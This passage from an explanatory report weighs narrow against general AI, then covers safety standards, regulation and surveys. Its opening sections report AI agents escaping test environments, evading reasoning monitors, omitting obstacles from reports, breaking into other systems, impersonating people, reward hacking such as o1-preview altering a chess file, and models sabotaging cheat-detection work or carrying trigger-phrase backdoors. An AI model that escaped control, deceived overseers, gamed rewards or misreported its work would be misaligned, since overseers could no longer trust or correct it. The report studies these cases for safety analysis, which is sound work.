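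In a separate incident on 20 September, an agent in training that OpenAI had meant to work offline reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours after the agent got out. The model was not GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI then paused training and tool use for its most capable models.

OpenAI resumed training after cutting off the models' internet access and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, as described in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). According to OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted in thezvi's commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports and, in some tests, better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI had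 held back GPT-6.1 partly because of how that model reported its work, so the problem does not appear to be completely fixed.

On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had told investigators about more than 80 times it lost control of agents in testing, and had made 27 of these incidents public. IBTimes UK notes that the figure does not mean there were 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. OpenAI denied neglecting safety and said that all large AI developers face such risks, according to Inc. Russia (2026). It has begun giving METR and three other outside organisations access to unreleased models and training data, though it can still withhold material.

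### Programs that exploit their rewards

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. Reward exploitation, also called reward hacking, occurs when a program earns the reward without doing what the developer wanted. OpenAI found examples while training the model that drove the July attack. In one, an agent had to recreate a program that it could test but not read. It found a way to access the original, copied it and received the reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Such cheating became more common as training went on.

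Reward exploitation is much older than general-purpose agents. In 2016 OpenAI described a program it had trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awarded points for hitting targets along the course, and the program found a lagoon where three of them kept reappearing. It circled there, repeatedly crashing and catching fire, and without finishing the race it scored about 20 per cent more than human players did on average. In 2018 researchers at the University of Freiburg reported that a program had found a bug in the arcade game Q*bert and used it to collect nearly a million points.

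Hand-written programs can do this too if they are allowed to change their own rules. Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat built before Cyc, gave its rules credit for useful discoveries. One of the rules it created gained a very high rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something valuable.

These programs went wrong in much the same way as OpenAI's agents, but they could not act outside the game or their own list of rules. In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, told language models to beat Stockfish, a strong chess engine, and gave them access to the computer's command line. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in about 37 per cent of its games, for example by altering the file that recorded the position, and succeeded in about 6 per cent. Stockfish cannot cheat this way because it can only choose among legal moves. The language model needed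 both to know about files and to have permission to change them, so the experiment does not separate the effect of its broad knowledge from the effect of its access to the computer.

### Narrow training with broad effects

The experiments on emergent misalignment are more directly about generality. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, on 6,000 short exchanges in which a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw it did not mention. They then asked the model about other subjects, such as what it would do if it ruled the world.

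Another language model rated about 20 per cent of the modified GPT-4o's answers to eight questions chosen to show the effect as misaligned. For example, the modified model recommended that AI enslave humanity and gave dangerous advice to someone who said they were bored. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. On a larger set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the modified model's rate was about 6 per cent.

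A control model trained on secure code remained normal, so further training on programming did not cause the misalignment. Another model learned from the same flawed code as the original, but in its examples the user asked for the flaws for a computer security class. It also showed almost no misalignment, which suggests that the harmful intent implied by the original examples mattered more than the code. A third model learned to write flawed code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. Its other answers were misaligned almost exclusively when the phrase was present, so a tester who did not know the phrase would have missed the problem.

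Later work confirmed the effect but found very different rates. In 2025 Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical, financial or sporting advice and got misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time. The effect appeared even in a very small model, with half a billion parameters. Craig Dickson repeated the original experiment on nine freely available models and found a rate below 1 per cent, still higher than before the training. Researchers at OpenAI found that training on a few hundred good examples removed most of the misalignment.

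Reward exploitation may have a similar effect. In a study Anthropic published in November 2025, a model learned to cheat on programming tasks after its developers gave it descriptions of the cheats. When they asked it to work on software for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in about 12 per cent of cases. If the training instructions said that cheating was allowed, the model still cheated, but the effect on its other behaviour largely disappeared.

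A language model uses the same weights to write code, give medical advice and discuss politics, so training that changes one kind of answer can change the others. A protein-structure model trained on bad examples would predict bad structures, but it gives no answers on other subjects that the training could change. This risk also affects specialised models that developers adapted from general ones. A hospital that tested such a model only on medicine could miss a change in how it handled other requests. If staff could use the model only to read X-rays, however, a change in its political answers would do no harm.

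Most of these experiments measured answers to questions, not what agents do over many steps. They also do not show that emergent misalignment caused the incidents of 2026. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to find out whether particular training runs can explain such misbehaviour.

### Whether generality was to blame

The incidents have at least four possible causes: broad knowledge, autonomy, training that rewards results, and badly set up tests. These factors were present together, and nobody has tested a narrow agent under the same conditions.

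Better test environments would have prevented much of the harm. Anthropic's models could not have reached real companies without the accidental connection, and OpenAI's agents might not have looked for a way out if all their tasks had been solvable. Some of AISI's prompts also wrongly implied that the task had no legitimate solution. But impossible tasks don't fully explain the behavior, because in other AISI runs an agent exceeded its instructions even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

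There is good evidence that training contributed to the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the unreleased model that drove the attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and unusually persistent, and that attempts to explore forbidden parts of its environment became more frequent during one of the training runs that produced it. This does not prove that the rewards caused the attack, but it shows that the behaviour developed before the July tests.

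The strongest evidence against an explanation based on breadth alone concerns autonomy. Agents that OpenAI allowed to work for longer were more likely to use the message board. In preliminary experiments after the attack, the company also found that a model's tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and controlling software that customers use. The model had the same knowledge in both conditions. These are the company's own results for safeguards that it sells, but if they are roughly right, how people deploy a general model can matter far more than its breadth.

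The incidents still took the form they did because the agents had broad abilities. The agents could work out which company might hold useful files, break into its computers and divide the work among hundreds of participants. The agent in AISI's exercise could also invent people and write to a stranger in their names. A specialised hacking program would have many of the same technical skills, but perhaps not the ability to deceive a maintainer. All these agents went beyond the narrow tasks they were given, so a narrow task does not by itself confine a general model.

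Narrow programs can also escape their makers' control. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a small hand-written program that copied itself between computers. He had misjudged how often it should copy itself to machines that already had it, and he could not stop it. It disabled thousands of computers, by a common estimate about a tenth of the internet at the time. Unlike Morris's program, which followed its written rules, OpenAI's agents devised new ways around each obstacle, and their wider abilities made the most difference there.

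Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to catch a reckless system while its failures are still small. But OpenAI's agents reached another company's production servers from a test environment, before they had proved reliable enough for important work. OpenAI's remedies, however, are much like those the two researchers recommend. It restricted the agents' network access, added monitoring and arranged for staff to pause any run if they cannot rule out a serious problem within 30 minutes.

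## Judgements of standards bodies, governments, experts and the public

Engineers had rules for software that could kill people long before the agent incidents of 2026. Committees write most of these rules by consensus, so the rules show what experienced people will approve. They are weaker evidence of how often learned systems fail, because a committee may reject a technique that nobody knows how to check, even if it hasn't measured the technique's failure rate.

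### IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the basic international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that closes a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Standards for cars, railways and factory machines build on it. Engineers give each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. For a function that works continuously, SIL 1 corresponds to a rate of between one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours and one in a million hours, and SIL 4 to between one in 100 million hours and one in a billion. Few engineers could demonstrate SIL 4 by testing alone, so the standard also prescribes stricter design methods at higher levels.

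Descriptions of IEC 61508's rule on artificial intelligence differ. According to Lundteigen's *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, the standard's current edition, from 2010, does not permit AI. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, from the chip maker Analog Devices, is more precise. It says that the standard is neutral about AI at SIL 1 and that AI is "not recommended" above that level. Lundteigen explains elsewhere that engineers may still use a "not recommended" technique if they justify it, so the rule strongly discourages AI above SIL 1 but does not ban it.

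The entry is also narrower than it sounds. Becker, Junginger and colleagues (2021), in *AI at work*, point out that it concerns AI used to correct faults, and that the standard does not address learning systems. Another part of the standard describes AI as an efficient way to predict and correct faults. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, adds that engineers can mostly check older, symbolic AI by ordinary methods, but that the standard's techniques cannot handle learned software whose internal workings nobody can analyse. Read literally, the entry discourages using an expert system with readable rules to correct faults, but does not mention using a neural network to detect pedestrians.

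The standard's general requirements are a bigger obstacle to the neural network. Lundteigen lists four that a learned system has trouble meeting:

- Its specification must be correct, but training data specify the behaviour only implicitly.
- It must be free of design faults, but reviewers cannot read through a trained network as they can ordinary code.
- It must be simple enough to understand.
- It must behave predictably every time, and a network trained on incomplete data may not.

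These are good reasons to think that people cannot check a learned system well enough, but they don't show how often such systems fail. The same requirements would exclude most hand-written software. For example, the engineering company ABB bans loops, one of the most ordinary features of a program, from safety functions on one of its controllers.

### How standards are starting to admit learned components

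One proposal is to replace fixed lists of methods with an argument made for each system. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) contends that simple rules linking each safety integrity level (SIL) to a set of measures will hardly work for machine learning. Developers would instead have to argue, with evidence, that their chosen measures are sufficient for the particular system. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, likewise says that alternative safety arguments will have to fill the gap between AI methods and conventional standards. This approach allows learned components but depends more on the assessor's judgement.

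The international bodies have moved in the same direction. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) is a technical report, so it gives guidance but imposes no requirements. A fuller series, TS 22440, is to follow. According to BSI, the British standards body, the series will cover three uses: AI inside a safety function, a conventional safety function that guards an AI system, and AI that helps engineers design or verify safety functions. Voting on a committee draft of the third part, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project record. For road vehicles, ISO (2024) has published a specification, PAS 8800, on applying the existing car-safety standard when developing AI systems.

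Ladkin doubts that TR 5469 covers all the systems it needs to. The document treats an AI component as a store of knowledge that a conventional program consults, for example to get a prediction. But in the early 2000s NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter in which a neural network helped to steer the aircraft without a program having to consult it. The network adjusted the commands to the control surfaces so that a pilot could keep flying normally after losing some of them. Engineers were thus willing to fly with learned components twenty years ago, though only in experiments over a nearly empty desert.

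### Aviation

DO-178C, which the American organisation RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE published in 2011, is the usual standard for software on aircraft. Developers write requirements, break them down into more detailed ones, link every piece of code to the requirement it serves, and then test the program against the requirements. For the most critical software, they must also show that the tests exercised every decision in the code. They must remove or explain any code that serves no requirement, because it might do something nobody intended.

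A neural network fits this scheme badly. Each of the small collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified in 2017 has about 13,000 weights, and nobody can say which requirement any given weight serves. The test of coverage also becomes almost meaningless, because a handful of inputs will run every line of the program but show very little about how the network responds to other inputs.

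DO-178C does not forbid neural networks, but it gives developers no practical way to get one approved for a critical role. Regulators have been working on an alternative. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach "learning assurance". Under it, developers would trace requirements to the data, show that the data cover the conditions in which the system will operate, and provide evidence that the network performs well on new inputs. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, starting with systems that assist people or work alongside them.

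The FAA, the American regulator, published a less detailed roadmap in 2024. It proposes starting with uses where failure would do little harm and learning from experience. It distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in flight, because the latter could change after an inspector approves them. An industry committee of SAE and EUROCAE set out to write a standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for networks that stay fixed in service. All three efforts concentrate on the easier case of fixed systems, so a system that keeps learning in flight has no clear route to approval.

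### The National Academies' report

The most thorough official assessment is *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), by the National Academies, which advise the American government on science. It uses commercial aviation as a demanding standard for comparison. At the 2022 rate for commercial jets, someone who took one flight a day would fly for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. The report also treats safety as a matter of degree. Engineers should estimate how likely and how severe each possible harm is, then reduce the risk below a level that society will tolerate. That level differs between a passenger jet and a military one.

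The committee concluded that perception systems built with machine learning will never be perfect, and that engineers have to design the rest of the system accordingly. But a system's safeguards may share its weaknesses. For example, a car permitted to drive itself only on motorways in clear weather needs to recognise fog. If it uses a learned vision system for this, it may drive in fog without detecting it. Detecting unfamiliar objects is also unreliable, because a network tends to learn only the features it needed in training. A network trained to tell cats from dogs, for instance, did not need to learn the features of wheels.

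The National Academies committee cites a classifier for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background. It also reports that medical imaging systems trained at a university hospital often do worse at hospitals with different patients, such as military veterans. On one well-known test of image recognition under deliberate attack, accuracy had not risen much above 70 per cent. The committee adds that formal verification does not scale to large networks, so engineers have to rely on testing.

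In its most quoted sentence, the report calls the gap between 95 and 99.99999999 per cent "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". Closing that gap means cutting failures from one in 20 to one in 10 billion, a factor of 500 million. The word "alone" is important, because a vision system that misreads one image in 20 can still be part of a much safer car if the car takes many images a second, uses several kinds of sensor and slows down when its readings are uncertain. The committee recommends that kind of design. It also says that learning has greatly expanded what safety-critical systems can do, and calls for new engineering methods and more research rather than a return to hand-written rules.

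It recommends that developers keep collecting data and retraining systems that work in the open world, because these systems will encounter new vehicles and new diseases. This makes reliability harder to prove, since under Thomas's conditions for using past operation as evidence, each retrained version needs a new operating record.

### A preference for narrow tools in policing

In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint that has not yet passed peer review, Relins and Birks (2026) of the University of Leeds recommend that police forces use a narrow tool wherever one would work and they have the data and expertise to build it. They want any force that chooses a general-purpose model instead to record why no narrow tool would do, and they want forces to pause operational use of general-purpose models until researchers have developed ways to evaluate them for particular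 police tasks.

Their main argument is that building a narrow tool forces developers to answer questions about safety. To train a system that predicts reoffending, they have to define the outcome, collect labelled cases and measure errors, which they can then compare across ethnic groups. A general-purpose model needs only a prompt, so a police force can start using one to summarise witness statements without deciding what counts as a good summary. A summary can also mislead by omission even if every sentence in it is true.

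They are equally critical of the usual remedy of having a person check the output. An officer can combine a risk score with other information, but can find the mistakes in a fluent two-page analysis only by working through the evidence again, which uses up the time the model was supposed to save. To show that fluency is a poor guide to accuracy, they cite an experiment with 19 language models and nearly 77,000 people, in which methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

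The argument is strongest for open-ended writing. Relins and Birks extend it to every tool built on a general-purpose model, but it is less convincing for a tool that only extracts fields from a form. A force could label 1,000 reports by hand and count how often the model extracts the wrong date. If the model made 20 mistakes, the true error rate on similar reports would probably be between 1 and 3 per cent, and the calculation would be the same for a narrow model. The error can be measured because the task is narrow. Still, a rule that covers every such tool is easier to enforce than one that depends on how each force uses the tool.

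They cite evidence of bias in facial recognition and in tools that predict reoffending, and they do not claim that narrow tools have a good record in criminal justice. They also accept that in many cases no narrow alternative will be viable. They base their argument on published research about general-purpose models and on reasoning about institutions, and do not compare the errors that police forces make with each kind of tool.

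### A demand for guarantees

In *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, a policy report for the New Lines Institute, an American think tank, Carchidi (2026) calls the distinction between narrow and general models "quaint". He divides systems by whether they come with guarantees. In his view, a system in a safety-critical role must be accurate and consistent, always giving the same output for the same input. He argues that systems with hand-coded knowledge can offer this within a narrow field, unlike large learned models.

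Some tools would fare differently under the two proposals. A facial-recognition system with a well-measured error rate is the kind of narrow tool that Relins and Birks prefer, but it would fail Carchidi's test because it is learned and comes with no guarantee. A large language model would meet neither Relins and Birks's preference nor Carchidi's test. Carchidi wants the American government to coordinate $1.5 billion of investment over five years in neuro-symbolic AI, which combines learned networks with explicit rules or logic. He also proposes a research institute funded with $80 million to $100 million over the same period.

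Part of his evidence, the results on planning puzzles from 2024, is out of date. That year, OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8 per cent of ordinary Blocksworld puzzles but only 23.6 per cent of those that needed at least 20 steps, while the classical planner Fast Downward solved them all. Corrêa and colleagues found that the best language models have since caught up with classical planners. The point about guarantees still holds, but a small program that checks each plan provides much of the guarantee, and a language model combined with such a checker is a simple neuro-symbolic system.

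Consistency is also less valuable than he suggests. Boeing's flight-control software consistently pushed the nose down when its sensor was wrong. He treats self-driving cars as an example of premature deployment, although Waymo's injury rate is far below that of human drivers. His strongest reply is that the research is a hedge, and the sum he asks for is small compared with what companies spend on learned models, so the research could be worthwhile even if neuro-symbolic AI is unlikely to succeed.

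### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, regulates both uses and models. It bans a few practices, such as some forms of social scoring, whatever the technology. It classes other uses as high-risk, including recruitment, education, policing and safety components in certain products. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, keep records, allow for human oversight and show that it is accurate enough before putting it on the market.

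Providers of general-purpose models have separate, mostly lighter duties. They must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. Its provider must then test it for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The threshold is a hundredth of Aguirre's proposed cap, and the Act places extra duties on providers of models above the threshold but doesn't prohibit the models.

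El-Mhamdi and colleagues blame lobbying by the makers of large models for what they see as heavier restrictions on some specialised ones. Their complaint is partly right. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that sells a small program for ranking job applicants has to show that the program ranks them accurately, while the provider of a general-purpose model does not have to show that it is accurate at any particular task. But a company that turns the general-purpose model into a recruitment tool takes on the same high-risk duties as the specialist. The Act also exempts some tools that perform only a narrow procedural task. The main gap is informal use, such as a manager pasting applications into a chatbot. This may bring the employer under the high-risk rules, but the authorities would have trouble finding out.

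An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The main dates are now:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission's power to enforce those duties |
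| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and policing |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as lifts |

For now, the Act places more duties on makers of general-purpose models than on makers of specialised high-risk systems. The complaint will be stronger from December 2027.

### Open letters and surveys

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on risks from AI, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among the first of more than 100,000 people to sign. The introduction says that AI tools may bring great benefits, so the statement fits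 the view that people should build tools but not systems that outperform humans at nearly everything. The prohibition would not cover present general-purpose models. The signatures show that some leading researchers share the concern, but not what proportion of researchers do, because the list records only people who agree.

Surveys come closer to measuring that share. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The median estimate of the chance that AI leads to human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question's wording. Such a large change from a small difference in wording suggests that many respondents had no firm estimate. Most of the people invited did not take part.

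A survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in March 2025, asked 475 people, most of them academics, about a choice close to the one between narrow and general systems. Seventy-seven per cent preferred to give priority to AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and 23 per cent preferred to pursue artificial general intelligence directly. But 70 per cent opposed halting research on general intelligence until people can fully control it. The question about priorities was loaded, because few people would choose an unacceptable balance of risk and benefit, and a general system might have an acceptable one.

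The Future of Life Institute also paid for a poll of 2,000 American adults in the weeks before it released its statement. Sixty-four per cent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 per cent supported fast development without regulation. The institute has a clear position, and people can easily agree with "until it is proven safe" because the wording includes no drawback. The answers are good evidence that Americans want caution about superhuman systems, but they do not show whether the same people would give up a chatbot they use every day for a set of narrower tools.

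### Governments and companies that favour general systems

Many governments support general-purpose AI. Relins and Birks cite the British government's AI Opportunities Action Plan as typical, along with an accompanying review's forecast that fully digitising public services would save more than £45 billion a year. The forecast covers all digitisation, including ordinary databases and online forms, so it is little help in judging how much of the saving requires a general-purpose model.

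The main American argument is competition. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 treats developing advanced AI as a race that the United States has to win, chiefly against China. Carchidi answers that the country that makes AI trustworthy enough for its most sensitive work will gain more than the one with the most capable models. Both claims are hard to test, but if rivals do gain a decisive advantage from general systems, a government that uses only narrow tools will fall behind in a way that comparisons of accuracy don't measure.

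Companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind know more than most outsiders about what general systems can do, but they also stand to profit from the benefits they forecast. Their customers have a simpler reason to prefer general models, which is cost. A narrow tool needs labelled data and specialist engineers, whereas a new use of a general model may need only a paragraph of instructions. This helps a small charity or a town council, but it is also why Relins and Birks fear that such uses will spread faster than anyone can check them.

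A government can support general systems and still doubt their reliability. The same American plan that speaks of winning a race acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and that this unpredictability makes advanced AI hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. It recommends more research on understanding and controlling the models while companies continue to build them.
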